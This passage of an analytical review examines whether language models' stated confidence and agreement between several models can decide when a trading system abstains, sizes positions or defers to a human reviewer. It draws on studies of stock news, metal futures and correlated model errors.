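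For deferral, the bottom of the ranking matters more. Suppose the model is right 51% of the time on average and its success rate rises evenly with rank. On the lowest tenth, it is then right about 46% of the time. That alone doesn't justify calling a person, because if the pattern were stable, the system could reverse those trades and be right 54% of the time, and a person would have to beat that. If the lowest-scored calls are instead coin flips, the reviewer in the earlier example (a $400 review, $10,000 at stake either way) must be right more than 52% of the time, only one percentage point below the 53% needed on an average case.

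### The test on stock news

Singh and Rezaeimanesh gave the models every headline about a company on a given day, four on average, in a single prompt. The headlines came from the data vendor FactSet and had no time of day, so the researchers matched each day's headlines with the next trading session to avoid trading on news before it was published. They then checked whether the share rose or fell between that session's open and close. They fitted everything on 15,034 company-days from 2021 and tested it on 31,888 from 2022 and 2023. The 18 configurations combined two models, five kinds of score (one available only for Qwen), and company names either visible or masked.

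The models' accuracy of about 51% was below the base rate of 53.8%, so always naming the more common direction would have done better. Recalibration did not help, because a rule that keeps a fixed share of cases would still select the same ones. Repeated sampling did not help either, because the answers were almost always unanimous.

The researchers tested fixed numerical cut-offs separately because recalibration can change which cases a fixed cut-off selects. They chose cut-offs on 2021 data, once to maximise accuracy and once to maximise the certainty-equivalent return, which is the average annual return minus a penalty for its variance. None of the 18 configurations showed a significant improvement on either goal in 2022–2023 after correction for multiple testing.

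This does not rule out a small gain. With the return-based cut-offs, 15 of the 18 estimates were positive, though this is weaker evidence than it would be if the configurations were independent, because they share two models, the same companies and the same days. The top tenth of the test data is about 3,200 company-days, so the standard error of its accuracy is at least 0.9 points, and more in practice because shares tend to move together. The test could easily have missed a gain of a point or two. At the stakes in the earlier example, a two-point gain is worth $400 a trade, the full cost of a review.

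The design probably contributed to the weak signal. Measuring returns from the next open leaves out the overnight price jump, which may already reflect most of the news. That is a fair test for anyone who can trade only at the open, but it is less informative about a system that reads headlines as they arrive.

The small size of the models also limits these results. Both are small by current standards, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, and *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which models of 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. No comparable test on share prices exists for the leading commercial models. In other domains, stated confidence can separate accurate forecasts from inaccurate ones well. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), a benchmark of football forecasts, accuracy rose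 from 49.8% in the lowest confidence group to 73.1% in the highest.

Football matches often have an obvious favourite, and a forecaster can be confident for that reason alone. The betting odds already reflect who the favourite is, much as share prices reflect what informed investors know. Confidence therefore helps an investor only if it indicates where the market is wrong. A larger model seems unlikely to close most of the gap, but that is a guess until someone tests it.

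### Position sizes depend on the numbers themselves

A system can also use confidence to decide how much to trade. Here recalibration matters a great deal, even though it leaves the ranking alone. Singh and Rezaeimanesh size each position in proportion to 2C − 1, where C is the confidence score, and make no trade when C is 0.50 or less. This is the Kelly fraction for an even-money bet. The success rates in this illustration are invented:

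| Stated confidence | Position from the stated score | Success rate in past data | Position from the corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0 |

The ranking is the same in both cases, but the positions add up to 1.40 with the stated scores and 0.10 with the corrected ones. A fund would multiply all positions by a constant, the scale, to reach its target level of risk, and the corrected scores need a scale 14 times as large. Switching from the corrected scores to the stated ones without changing the scale would make the positions 14 times too big, or as big as the fund's limits allow. Multiplying every score-based position by the same number has no effect once the fund refits the scale. Only changes in the positions' relative sizes, or in which trades drop to zero, can improve the result.

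The researchers used nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and held each position for five sessions. They charged 0.05% of the value of each trade and used 2021 data to choose scales that would give 5% annual volatility. Applying the scale fitted for corrected scores to the stated scores lowered the certainty-equivalent return for eight of the nine models. Average volatility was 11.8%, compared with 8.4% when that scale was applied to the corrected scores. Applying the scale fitted for stated scores to the corrected scores gave an average volatility of 3.3%.

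Pairing each set of scores with its own scale gave these results for 2022–2023, averaged into one portfolio of all nine models:

| Sizing method | Certainty-equivalent return (% a year) | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Equal size on every call, confidence ignored | −0.8 | 0.05 |
| Stated confidence, fixed scale | 2.7 | 0.44 |
| Corrected confidence, fixed scale | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| Stated confidence, scale adjusted monthly | 6.6 | 1.42 |
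| Corrected confidence, scale adjusted monthly | 8.2 | 1.86 |

With a fixed scale, correcting the scores added 9.2 points a year (95% interval 4.1 to 14.6). A good part of this gain came from Qwen2.5-7B, whose uncorrected system ran at more than twice the intended risk and had a certainty-equivalent return of −25.5%. Without that model, the gain was 5.5 points.

Most of the gain disappeared once the system adjusted its scale about every month to bring volatility back to target. The corrected scores then added 1.6 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.1. This adaptive risk control needs no information about which calls are right, yet it alone raised the Sharpe ratio of the stated scores from 0.44 to 1.42. Much of the apparent benefit of better confidence therefore came from correcting badly scaled risk.

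A placebo test supports the same conclusion. Singh and Rezaeimanesh shuffled the record of right and wrong calls, refitted the correction and the scale, and repeated this 300 times. The real result beat 299 of the shuffled ones, but only by 3.6 points on average. More than half of the 9.2 points therefore appeared even when the correction was fitted to shuffled records. They interpret the result as evidence for the fitted system as a whole and do not claim that it can beat the market.

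They also tested dropping trades and resizing them separately. Using the corrected scores only to drop trades, with equal sizes for the rest, added 3.9 points, while resizing without dropping any added 8.5. Dropping trades is closer to what a deferral rule does, and it captured less than half of the benefit. Sizing still affects deferral indirectly, because a review is worth more on a larger position. A system with inflated scores would take positions that are too large and then send too many of them to people for review.

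### The same signal in 2024 and 2025

Singh and Rezaeimanesh extended the sizing test to 12,911 company-days from 2024 and 2025 with five of the models. They refitted the correction and the scales on each year and tested them on the next, from 2022 to 2025. The average gain from matched scores and scales fell to between 0.7 and 1.5 points a year, depending on the correction method, and none of the three methods produced a significant gain after adjustment for multiple tests. Nearly all the gain in the original period had come from 2022.

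Stated confidence also became a weaker signal, with its resolution falling from 0.17–0.19% of uncertainty in 2022–2023 to 0.04–0.08% in 2024–2025. As a result, the maximum possible accuracy gain from keeping only the most confident tenth of decisions fell from about 6.3 percentage points to between 3 and 4.

Even those figures may overstate the scores' resolution. Measured resolution cannot be negative, so noise pushes it up. If an analyst sorts 12,911 independent cases into ten groups by a score unrelated to the outcomes, the measured resolution will average about 0.07% of uncertainty. The comparison is rough because the published figures pool several models' answers about the same events, but the later values are small enough that the true resolution could be close to zero. In 2025, the calls with the highest confidence no longer earned more than those with lower confidence.

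The decline does not closely match the trading results. Matched sizing did worst in 2023, when resolution was best and the shares in the sample rose strongly. The models came out after 2023, so their training data could also have included news about the 2022–2023 outcomes. Masking the company names did not change the sizing gain, which is evidence against the models simply recalling what happened to particular shares, but they could still have used broader knowledge of how markets moved.

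### An earlier test on metal futures

The result that most often favours abstention comes from an older paper, *Trading via Selective Classification* (Chalkidis and Savani, 2021). The paper tested abstention on gold, silver, copper, platinum and palladium futures, using half-hourly data from February 2011 to May 2019. Four kinds of model, each with four sets of inputs drawn from prices and trading volume, predicted whether the price would rise or fall in the next half hour. Testing was walk-forward, with a new six-month test period each time, and the system chose its confidence cut-off using data from the previous two months.

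Abstaining improved accuracy in all 16 cases. The models were right 51.2% to 53.7% of the time when they acted on every interval, and 52.2% to 56.5% of the time when they acted on only 37% to 63% of intervals. The best result came from an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, with the richest inputs. Its accuracy rose from 53.7% to 56.5% when it acted on 38% of intervals. Each figure is based on tens of thousands of intervals, so a rise of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

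The trading results are less clear. Chalkidis charged slippage, the difference between the expected and actual price, as a fraction of a tick, the smallest price step on the exchange. With slippage of 0.3 ticks per contract, abstaining raised the Sharpe ratio in 13 of the 16 cases, but nine of the 16 abstaining strategies still lost money, including every LSTM. The most accurate LSTM had a Sharpe ratio of −0.43.

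A rise in a negative Sharpe ratio is weak evidence of better decisions, because skipping trades at random has a similar effect. If a strategy keeps a random share φ of independent trades, its average return is multiplied by φ and its volatility by √φ, so its Sharpe ratio is multiplied by √φ. That LSTM had a ratio of −0.69 before abstaining, and multiplying this by √0.38 gives the reported −0.43. The calculation ignores changes in slippage, but it suggests that the extra accuracy brought no financial benefit there.

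However, abstention turned a loss into a profit in five cases, which random skipping cannot do. It raised the Sharpe ratio of a simple feed-forward network with the most basic inputs from −0.35 to 0.33. Chalkidis also tested models with a third answer, "flat", for small price moves. Abstention raised the Sharpe ratio in all 16 of those cases, and four ended above zero, the highest at 0.57. If the ratios are annual, as is usual, the standard error over about seven and a half years is around 0.36, so none of the profits is clearly distinguishable from zero.

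These results conflict less with the stock-news study than they seem to. The resolution bound can also be used to calculate the minimum resolution needed for an observed gain. A rise of 2.9 points at 38% coverage requires resolution of at least 0.2% of uncertainty, which is within the range that Singh and Rezaeimanesh found. The actual resolution for the futures may be higher, but the reported gains don't require a much better confidence score than the language models had.

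Several differences may explain the more favourable conclusion. Chalkidis trained the models directly on price moves, while the language models were not trained for that task. The futures models also had higher base accuracy and new cut-offs every six months, whereas the stock-news cut-offs stayed fixed for two years. Half-hour moves in futures in the 2010s may have been easier to predict than next-day moves in Nasdaq-100 shares in the 2020s. Unlike Singh and Rezaeimanesh, Chalkidis did not correct for the number of configurations tested.

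### Other tests since 2025

Research on statistical models of share returns gives some support to abstention. *The Uncertainty of Machine Learning Predictions in Asset Pricing* (2025) derives a rule under which investors hold none of a share when its expected return is too uncertain. Portfolios built this way had higher Sharpe ratios than benchmarks that ignored forecast uncertainty. The rule depends on the size of the expected return as well as confidence in it, which may be why it does better than a cut-off on the probability of being right. The result applies to models that don't have too many adjustable parameters for the data.

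*Towards Explainable and Reliable AI in Finance* (2025) uses a second model to judge a first model's forecasts for 20 large US shares. Filtering with the second model reduced the number of trades and raised their precision, but higher precision does not establish higher profit, as the metal futures show. *When Alpha Breaks* (2026) studies models that rank stocks and finds that uncertainty can be used to rank shares by their risk of error, but does not reliably detect a failure of the whole model.

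A system can also use its recent record to decide when to abstain. In *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions*, MohammadpourAzari, Zarei and Fazli (2026) built a controller that can follow a signal, do the opposite or fall back on a default portfolio that ignores it. The controller acts on the signal only if the most recent completed outcomes, at least 25 and at most 50, show a gain that passes a statistical test. Before adding the controller, they tested the signal on 82 shares they had set aside, using daily data from 2017 to 2025 and a trading cost of 0.05%. The reversed signal, which they had specified in advance, did not beat an equal-weighted portfolio, and a later check found that following the signal did not either.

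With the controller in place, wealth stayed within 0.16% of the default portfolio's, partly because the design already kept 80% of the capital in the default strategy. Abstention protected the investor from a bad signal but did not identify any good trades in it.

Raising the confidence cut-off can also make a bad strategy look better simply because the strategy trades less. *A Frequency-Controlled Comparison of Tick- and Minute-Based Information Bars for Cryptocurrency Markets* (2026) raised the cut-off on models that traded bitcoin over six years. One of them, a support vector machine, lost 73.3% over 5,279 trades at a cut-off of 0.55 and 17.3% over 212 trades at 0.75. The total loss shrank, but the more confident trades lost more on average, about 0.09% each compared with 0.025%, if each trade reinvested the whole account. The models' AUC for telling price rises from falls was about 0.50,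 which is chance level.

*FinAbstain* (Torres, Cheng and Huang, 2026) describes a system that can refer uncertain forecasts to an analyst. Its tables show higher accuracy and a better Sharpe ratio with abstention, but the paper labels all the values as simulated, so they are not evidence of performance.

Confidence separates good forecasts from bad ones most clearly over horizons of a few seconds. *UQ-LOB* (Edward Manoharan, Baltakys and colleagues, 2026) uses records of buy and sell orders for seven cryptocurrencies to forecast price moves over 5, 10 and 15 seconds. The model predicts the size of each move and the uncertainty of that prediction, and its confidence score is the predicted size divided by the uncertainty. Forecasts are measured by F1, which for rises combines the share of predicted rises that occur with the share of actual rises that the model predicts, and likewise for falls.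 At five seconds, the average F1 for rises and falls was 0.42 on all forecasts and 0.57 on the most confident tenth.

Part of that increase arises because the most confident forecasts include fewer cases in which the price hardly moves, which alone raises the F1 of a random guess from 0.34 towards a maximum of 0.50. The five-second result is still above that maximum, but the 15-second result, 0.51, is barely above it. The researchers therefore looked at only the largest third of actual moves, where a random guess scores about 0.5 at every confidence level. At five seconds, the F1 for falls increased from 0.69 in the more confident half of forecasts to 0.88 in the top 1%, and the F1 for rises increased from 0.63 to 0.83.

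That is good evidence that the score ranks directional calls, though a trader cannot know in advance which moves will be large. The test covered only two weeks and did not simulate trading or deduct fees. At these speeds, the score could only be used to skip trades or change position size, because the forecast expires before a person could open the case.

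## What does agreement between models show?

When several models give the same answer, each may have found good evidence for it, or they may all have made the same error. Their agreement is evidence that the answer is right only to the extent that their errors are independent, and language models from different companies make many of the same errors. Disagreement between models identifies difficult cases in some text-labelling tasks, but there is little evidence that it does so for investment decisions. No study discussed here tests what happens when a person takes over the trades on which models disagree.

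### What the models have in common

A developer can train several copies of one model for the same task, varying the seed (the random numbers that set a model's starting point) or the sample of past data used for each copy. The copies have the same structure and nearly the same information, so disagreement between them mainly shows how much an answer depends on the seed or the sample. If the data contain nothing about a pending lawsuit, none of the copies will account for it.

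Zhao and colleagues distinguish such ensembles from repeated sampling of one fixed model, which gave almost unanimous answers on stock news. They cite financial research in which a system uses disagreement among independently trained networks to adjust the size of a hedge, a position that offsets the risk of another. The system does this without referring the decision to a person.

Storing a model at lower numerical precision is an easy way to get a second model to compare it with. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compares an 8-bit copy of a small language model with lower-precision copies. Comparing the two copies detected errors about as well as the entropy of the 8-bit copy's answer probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread and doesn't require running a second copy. With a 3-bit copy, one measure of the distance between the two copies' probabilities tended to be higher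 when the 8-bit copy was right than when it was wrong (AUROC 0.410 for detecting errors, where 0.5 is chance). The 3-bit copy answered almost at random, so it differed most from the 8-bit copy where the 8-bit copy was most confident. Disagreement with a poor second model can therefore send the wrong cases to a reviewer.

A fund can instead combine different types of model, such as a linear regression, a set of decision trees and a neural network. Each type makes different assumptions about how company accounts or past prices relate to returns, so a wrong assumption in one doesn't necessarily affect the others. But if all three are trained on the same ten years of prices, they can all pick up a pattern that held only in those years.

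Language models from different companies differ in more ways, including their architecture and the feedback that shaped their answers, but the companies train them on much of the same public text. A fund therefore has to measure how independent the models are, and the result depends on the measure it chooses.

### Vote share, dispersion and error correlation

Vote share is the proportion of models that give the most common answer. If five of seven models expect a stock to rise, the vote share is 5/7, or about 71%. With three models and two possible answers, the vote share can only be 2/3 or 1, so it sorts decisions into two groups.

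Dispersion is how far apart numerical forecasts are, usually measured by their standard deviation. It can rank cases in the opposite order to vote share. Return forecasts of +0.1%, +0.1% and −0.1% split the vote but have a standard deviation of only about 0.1 percentage points. Forecasts of +1%, +2% and +6% are all positive but have a standard deviation of 2.6 points. A system that decides only whether to buy needs the vote share, while one that sets the size of a position also needs the dispersion.

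If one model usually gives larger numbers than the others, its scores will account for most of the dispersion between models. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) therefore rescale each model's scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one before measuring how far apart the scores are on a given case.

A system can compute vote share and dispersion before it trades. Computing error correlation requires past outcomes, and the result describes a pair of models over many cases rather than any single decision. The correlation shows how much weight to give the two models' agreement.

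### Three models that are right 55% of the time

Suppose three models each predict the direction of a share price correctly 55% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.55³ = 16.64% of cases and all three are wrong in 0.45³ = 9.11%. All three agree in 25.75% of cases, and when they do, they are right 16.64/25.75 = 64.6% of the time.

If the models instead share a single draw in 60% of cases, all three are right together in 55% of those cases and wrong together in 45%. In the other 40% they remain independent. They are then unanimous in 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.2575 = 70.3% of all cases, and unanimous and right in 0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.1664 = 39.66%, so only 56.4% of unanimous calls are right. Shared error makes agreement nearly three times as common and removes most of the accuracy it adds over a single model's 55%.

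In this example, the share of cases with a common draw equals the correlation between any two models' errors:

| Error correlation | Unanimous cases | Right when unanimous | Right when split two to one | Right overall (majority vote) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.8% | 64.6% | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.3 | 48.0% | 58.6% | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| 0.6 | 70.3% | 56.4% | 55.0% | 56.0% |
| 0.9 | 92.6% | 55.3% | 55.0% | 55.2% |

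When the models split two to one, the majority is right 55% of the time, exactly as often as a single model on an average case. The extra models therefore make the system neither better nor worse than a single model on these decisions.

Disagreement is more informative when there are only two models and they are equally accurate. When they disagree, one must be wrong, and it is equally likely to be either, so each is right exactly half the time whatever their error correlation. At the costs in the earlier example, the system should then abstain unless it can ask a person who is right more than 52.5% of the time on those cases. The two models disagree in 49.5% of cases if their errors are independent and in 19.8% if the error correlation is 0.6.

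Shared error also makes it harder to test whether agreement helps, because it narrows the gap in accuracy between unanimous and split votes. With independent errors, the gap is 9.6 percentage points, and detecting it at two standard errors takes about 570 trades. With a correlation of 0.6 between errors, the gap is 1.4 points, and detecting it takes about 24,000 trades.

Adding more models helps less than the classic theory of voting suggests. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) applies that theory, the Condorcet jury theorem, to committees of models. Under the theorem, if each model is right more than half the time and the models' errors are independent, the accuracy of a majority vote approaches 100% as the committee grows. For example, if 101 independent models were each right 55% of the time, their majority vote would be right about 84% of the time.

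*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses a case with correlated errors. Each model has a hidden score on every question, made up of a factor common to all the models and a part of its own, and the model errs when the score falls below a cut-off. If each model is right 55% of the time and the hidden scores have a correlation of 0.3, a majority vote would be right only 59% of the time, even with an unlimited number of models. Voting averages out the separate parts of the scores but not the common factor.

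### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. The data were answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, which rank models on standard tests. On Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. On HuggingFace, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

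More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, the regression estimates imply that agreement on wrong answers is about 13.5 points higher for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only 2.2 points. On HuggingFace, the same increase in accuracy adds 5.0 points, less than a shared company (6.6) or a shared architecture (7.6). Switching suppliers therefore seems to make models' errors somewhat more independent, but a fund that replaces two mediocre models with two excellent ones may lose more independence than it gains from the switch.

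Faulty answer keys may explain part of the link between accuracy and shared mistakes. If the official answer to a question is wrong, accurate models will tend to agree on the right one, and the benchmark will count this as a shared mistake. Accurate models also make fewer errors, and those are probably on questions with an especially plausible wrong option.

The same study also had models grade other models' answers. On Helm, the judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. The effect was often larger when both models came from the same company. If an investment firm has a second model approve the first one's trades, the second could likewise approve mistakes that both models make, so a high approval rate could be falsely reassuring.

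### Majority votes against single models

Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026), a legal benchmark, tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

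The paper's conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong. The average accuracy of the 15 models was 74.6%, so the vote did almost ten points better than a model picked at random. It also beat 11 of the 15 models, losing to the four strongest because it weighted every model equally, including two that were right less than 60% of the time. Voting is a poor choice if a firm already knows which model is best, but past performance is a less reliable guide to the best model in markets than in law exams.

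Manrique and colleagues also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and interpret this as knowledge that the group has but cannot use. The figure doesn't support that interpretation, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions. For up-or-down predictions, two models that always contradict each other would score 100% on this measure.

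Votes on financial text follow the same pattern. *FinGREAT* (2026) had five open models classify relationships described in financial passages and compared their labels with those of three commercial models. The five-model majority matched the commercial models on 79.9%, 87.3% and 84.8% of passages. That was better than four of the five models individually, but worse than Gemma 4 31B, which matched them on 85.7%, 90.8% and 88.4%. These figures measure agreement with other language models, so shared mistakes could raise them.

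More elaborate voting rules recover some of the loss. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) tests rules that also use the relationships between the models' answers. In combinations of four models, one such rule was about one to three percentage points more accurate than a simple majority. That would be a large gain on a trade, but those models were right 80% to 90% of the time. Learning which models to give more weight is much harder when each is right 52% of the time.

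### Two misleading measures of shared error

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This measure is useful only if there is more than one possible wrong answer. On an up-or-down call there is only one, so two models that are both wrong always agree, even if their errors are independent. A fund therefore can't use the measure to find out whether its trading models' errors on such calls are related.

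Models can make similar errors when they forecast probabilities. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Spiro concludes that the models are in effect one noisy forecaster, so consulting all three is only slightly more informative than consulting one.

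But both errors contain the same outcome, which creates a correlation of its own. Two forecasters who always say 50% both have an error of −0.5 when the answer is yes and +0.5 when it is no. Their errors correlate perfectly, although neither has said anything about any question. Two people who draw unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1 would also have highly correlated errors. Random numbers have a variance of 1/12, and outcomes split evenly between yes and no have a variance of 1/4. The correlation between the two people's errors is therefore

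(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75,

almost the same as the correlation that Spiro reports for the three language models.

A correlation of 0.77 is therefore poor evidence that the language models' errors are dependent, though they may be. Spiro contrasts this figure with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters. The comparison is fair only if that research defined errors in the same way and used questions with about as much uncertainty.

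Spiro's Brier scores, average errors and correlations imply that two models' forecasts typically differed by between 25 and 29 percentage points (root mean square). The gap can be calculated from these figures because the outcome cancels when one model's error is subtracted from another's. If a single oracle's forecasts were that noisy, averaging them could improve accuracy considerably.

Averaging the models' forecasts gives a Brier score that is lower than their average score by exactly the average squared distance between each forecast and the average forecast. For the three models, that is 0.1753 − 0.0257, or about 0.150, which is better than the 0.161 scored by Claude, the best single model. The Metaculus community did much better still, at 0.084. Some of the models had probably seen the answers to some questions in training, so their scores probably overstate their forecasting ability.

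The distortion is worse for return forecasts. If daily share returns have a standard deviation of 2% and two unrelated forecasts each have a standard deviation of 0.2%, the correlation between their errors is 4/(4 + 0.04) = 0.99. Nearly all of each error is the day's return, which is the same for both models whether or not they reason alike. The résumé-rating test in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* has a milder version of this weakness, because it subtracts the same human rating from both models' scores.

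### Better ways to measure shared error

For up-or-down calls, a fund can compare how often two models are both wrong with the product of their error rates. In the three-model example, each model is wrong 45% of the time, so two independent models would both be wrong 20.25% of the time. If they share 60% of their draws, both are wrong 35.1% of the time. Dividing the 14.85-point excess by 0.45 × 0.55 gives an error correlation of 0.6.

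The fund doesn't even need to match the two models' errors case by case. On an up-or-down call,

share both wrong = (agreement rate + first error rate + second error rate − 1)/2.

If two models agree on 80.2% of calls and each is wrong on 45%, both are wrong on (0.802 + 0.45 + 0.45 − 1)/2 = 35.1% of calls. When accuracy is this close to one half, a high agreement rate is strong evidence of shared error, because the models aren't right often enough for shared knowledge to explain the agreement.

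The calculation is worth repeating separately for days when the price rose and days when it fell, because two models that usually predict a rise will both be wrong when the market falls, even if they have nothing else in common. That is a shared risk, but the remedy is to correct their bias toward predicting rises rather than to look for a third model.

For probability forecasts, a researcher can correlate the forecasts separately for questions that resolved yes and those that resolved no. The random forecasters then have a correlation of zero, and for those who always say 50% the correlation is undefined because their forecasts never vary. A high correlation can still reflect shared knowledge as well as shared mistakes. To judge whether using several models is worth the expense, which is the more practical question, a researcher can compare the Brier score of their average forecast with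 the models' individual scores.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) proposes a measure that works with any number of possible answers. Among cases in which at least one of two models is wrong, it takes the share in which both give the same wrong answer, subtracts the share expected by chance, and divides by the largest possible difference. A score of 0 means no more shared failure than chance, and 1 means that whenever one model is wrong, the other gives the same wrong answer. For two of the three example models, the observed share is 0.351/0.549 = 0.64 and the expected share is 0.29, so the score is (0.64 − 0.29)/(1 − 0.29) = 0.49.

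The chance level is estimated from how often all the other models choose each wrong option. Comparing two models' agreement with this level shows whether they are unusually alike. On multiple-choice questions, however, this method counts part of the error that all models share as chance. A firm worried that its whole panel will be wrong together should therefore also check the joint error rate.

Tieman and Markou applied the measure to 38 models on ten benchmarks to see which pairs fail together. Similarity in the meaning of two models' free-text answers hardly mattered. The average score was 0.141 for the most similar fifth of pairs and 0.139 for the least similar. Shared patterns in the sequence of characters, measured by compressing the texts together, mattered more. The score fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar, so even the least similar pairs failed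 together more than chance would produce. The tests were on subjects such as mathematics and science, and nobody has yet shown that the relationship holds for trades.

### Does disagreement mark the hard cases?

Boustanifar and Mansouri ran the most direct financial test and found no link between disagreement among models and later disagreement or error among people. They collected 1,946 earnings calls that S&P 500 companies held in 2024, in which managers answered analysts' questions. Seven models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored the answers on 13 measures, including sentiment, uncertainty and political risk, using the same definitions, scales and instructions.

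For each call, the researchers averaged the dispersion of the seven models' scores across all 13 measures. They tested whether this average predicted five outcomes: the spread of analysts' next forecasts, the error in the analysts' average forecast, the gap between buying and selling prices, trading volume and the variance of returns. None of the relationships was statistically significant, and three of the estimates were slightly negative.

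That test is fairly demanding because the regressions also included how much analysts had disagreed before the call, so model disagreement had to add something new. Averaging across 13 measures may hide a useful signal in one of them, such as sentiment. None of the outcomes shows whether a trade based on the models' scores would have been right. The result is good evidence that disagreement over the text isn't a general sign of an ambiguous company report, but weaker evidence that it could never flag a bad trade.

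Much of the variation in scores came from differences between the models. On average, only 34% of it reflected agreement between the models about how the calls differed. Another 33% came from some models scoring consistently higher or lower than others, and 32% came from individual models' responses to particular calls. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.52, ranging from 0.85 for sentiment to 0.23 for the proportion of specific words, such as names, dates and amounts of money.

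The correlation for specific words is low mostly because the models misjudged the length of the text. Some estimated it at a tenth of its true length and others at more than twice its true length. Replacing their estimates with the correct word count doubled the correlation to 0.47. For the retailer Best Buy, OpenAI's model scored political risk at 0.75 because the managers had discussed import tariffs, while Alibaba's Qwen noted the same discussion and gave a score of 0. A person reviewing that case would have to decide what counts as political risk, but a firm could define it once in its instructions instead of deciding for each call.

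Models did not agree more on calls where they stated high confidence. When both models in a pair were at or above their own median confidence, the average correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.48, and it fell as low as 0.33 under stricter definitions of high confidence.

Newer models disagree less. Boustanifar and Mansouri rescored 250 of the calls with models that OpenAI and Google offered in September 2026. The correlation between the two companies' models rose from 0.37 to 0.61 for specific words and from 0.68 to 0.73 for the clarity of managers' answers. The scores for specific words also moved closer to a direct count, so the models had become more accurate as well as more alike. The clarity scores can't be checked this way because there is no correct answer to compare them with.

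### Tasks where disagreement does help

Disagreement has been more useful in tasks where an expert can establish the right answer. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) used GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to label 825 statements that experts had already labelled. The more the three models disagreed, the less accurate their majority label was. The study comes close to testing deferral, because its aim was to direct experts' time to the difficult cases. Predictions varied much more between models from different companies than between models from the same company, and asking a model to imitate different experts produced little variation.

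A second model can also check an answer without producing one of its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable the words of the first model's answer are according to the second model. A high value suggests an error even when the first model's confidence is high, and the method needs no record of past right and wrong answers. But it works only if the second model doesn't share the first model's mistake.

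*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a software project in which language models translated program code. When the developers tried a second model to save money, it disagreed with the first on one piece of code, which led them to an error their tests had missed. The paper concludes that disagreement between models is strong evidence that something should be checked, while agreement is weak evidence of correctness because models share training data.

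That asymmetry depends on whether a person can check which model is right. A programmer can do so by running both versions of the code. A portfolio manager who sees one model predict a rise and another predict a fall knows that one of them is wrong, but usually can't find out which until the price has moved.

Disagreement also identifies hard cases much better when some cases are easy. Suppose half of all cases are easy and half are hard, and three models make independent errors within each half:

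| Accuracy on easy and hard cases | Split votes on easy cases | Split votes on hard cases | Share of split votes that are hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 55% | 14% | 74% | 84% |
| 60% and 50% | 72% | 75% | 51% |

The first row could describe text labelling, where a split vote is a good reason to call an expert. The second row is closer to stock-picking, though its figures are still optimistic. In that row, a split vote is barely more likely on a hard case than on an easy one, because three models that are each right 60% of the time disagree almost as often as three models guessing at random. This is probably the main reason to doubt that results from labelling tasks will carry over to price forecasts, and it applies even if case difficulty is the only reason the models' errors coincide.

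Some financial tasks, such as checking documents, resemble those in the first row. In *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether company reports complied with international accounting standards. All three agreed on 55.8% of 20,000 items and split two to one on 44.0%. If every disputed item went to a person, people would have to review about 8,800 items, so most firms would need another way to rank them.

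### Filtering information by agreement

TrustTrade is the clearest attempt to use agreement in a trading system. Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026), in *TrustTrade*, have several language-model agents research the same share separately, covering its accounts, market data, news and investor sentiment. The system splits the agents' reports into individual claims and links claims from different reports if they are similar enough in meaning and, where they contain numbers, in value. Each linked group then receives the score

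S = α × support + (1 − α) × cohesion.

Support is the share of agents whose reports contain a claim in the group, cohesion is the average similarity between those claims, and α sets the balance between the two. If two of three agents report revenue growth of about 12% and their claims have a similarity of 0.9, the score at α = 0.5 is 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.78. The system uses claims with high scores as evidence for the trading decision and gives less weight to the rest. It neither skips trades because of disagreement nor passes them to a person.

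In a simulation on Apple, Google and Nvidia shares in the first quarter of 2024, this filter raised the average return from about 10% to about 26%. The maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak, also rose, from about 3% to about 8%. The return per point of drawdown barely changed, from 3.3 to 3.25. A trader could have got a similar result by taking larger positions in the same shares, so the higher return doesn't show that agreement led to better decisions.

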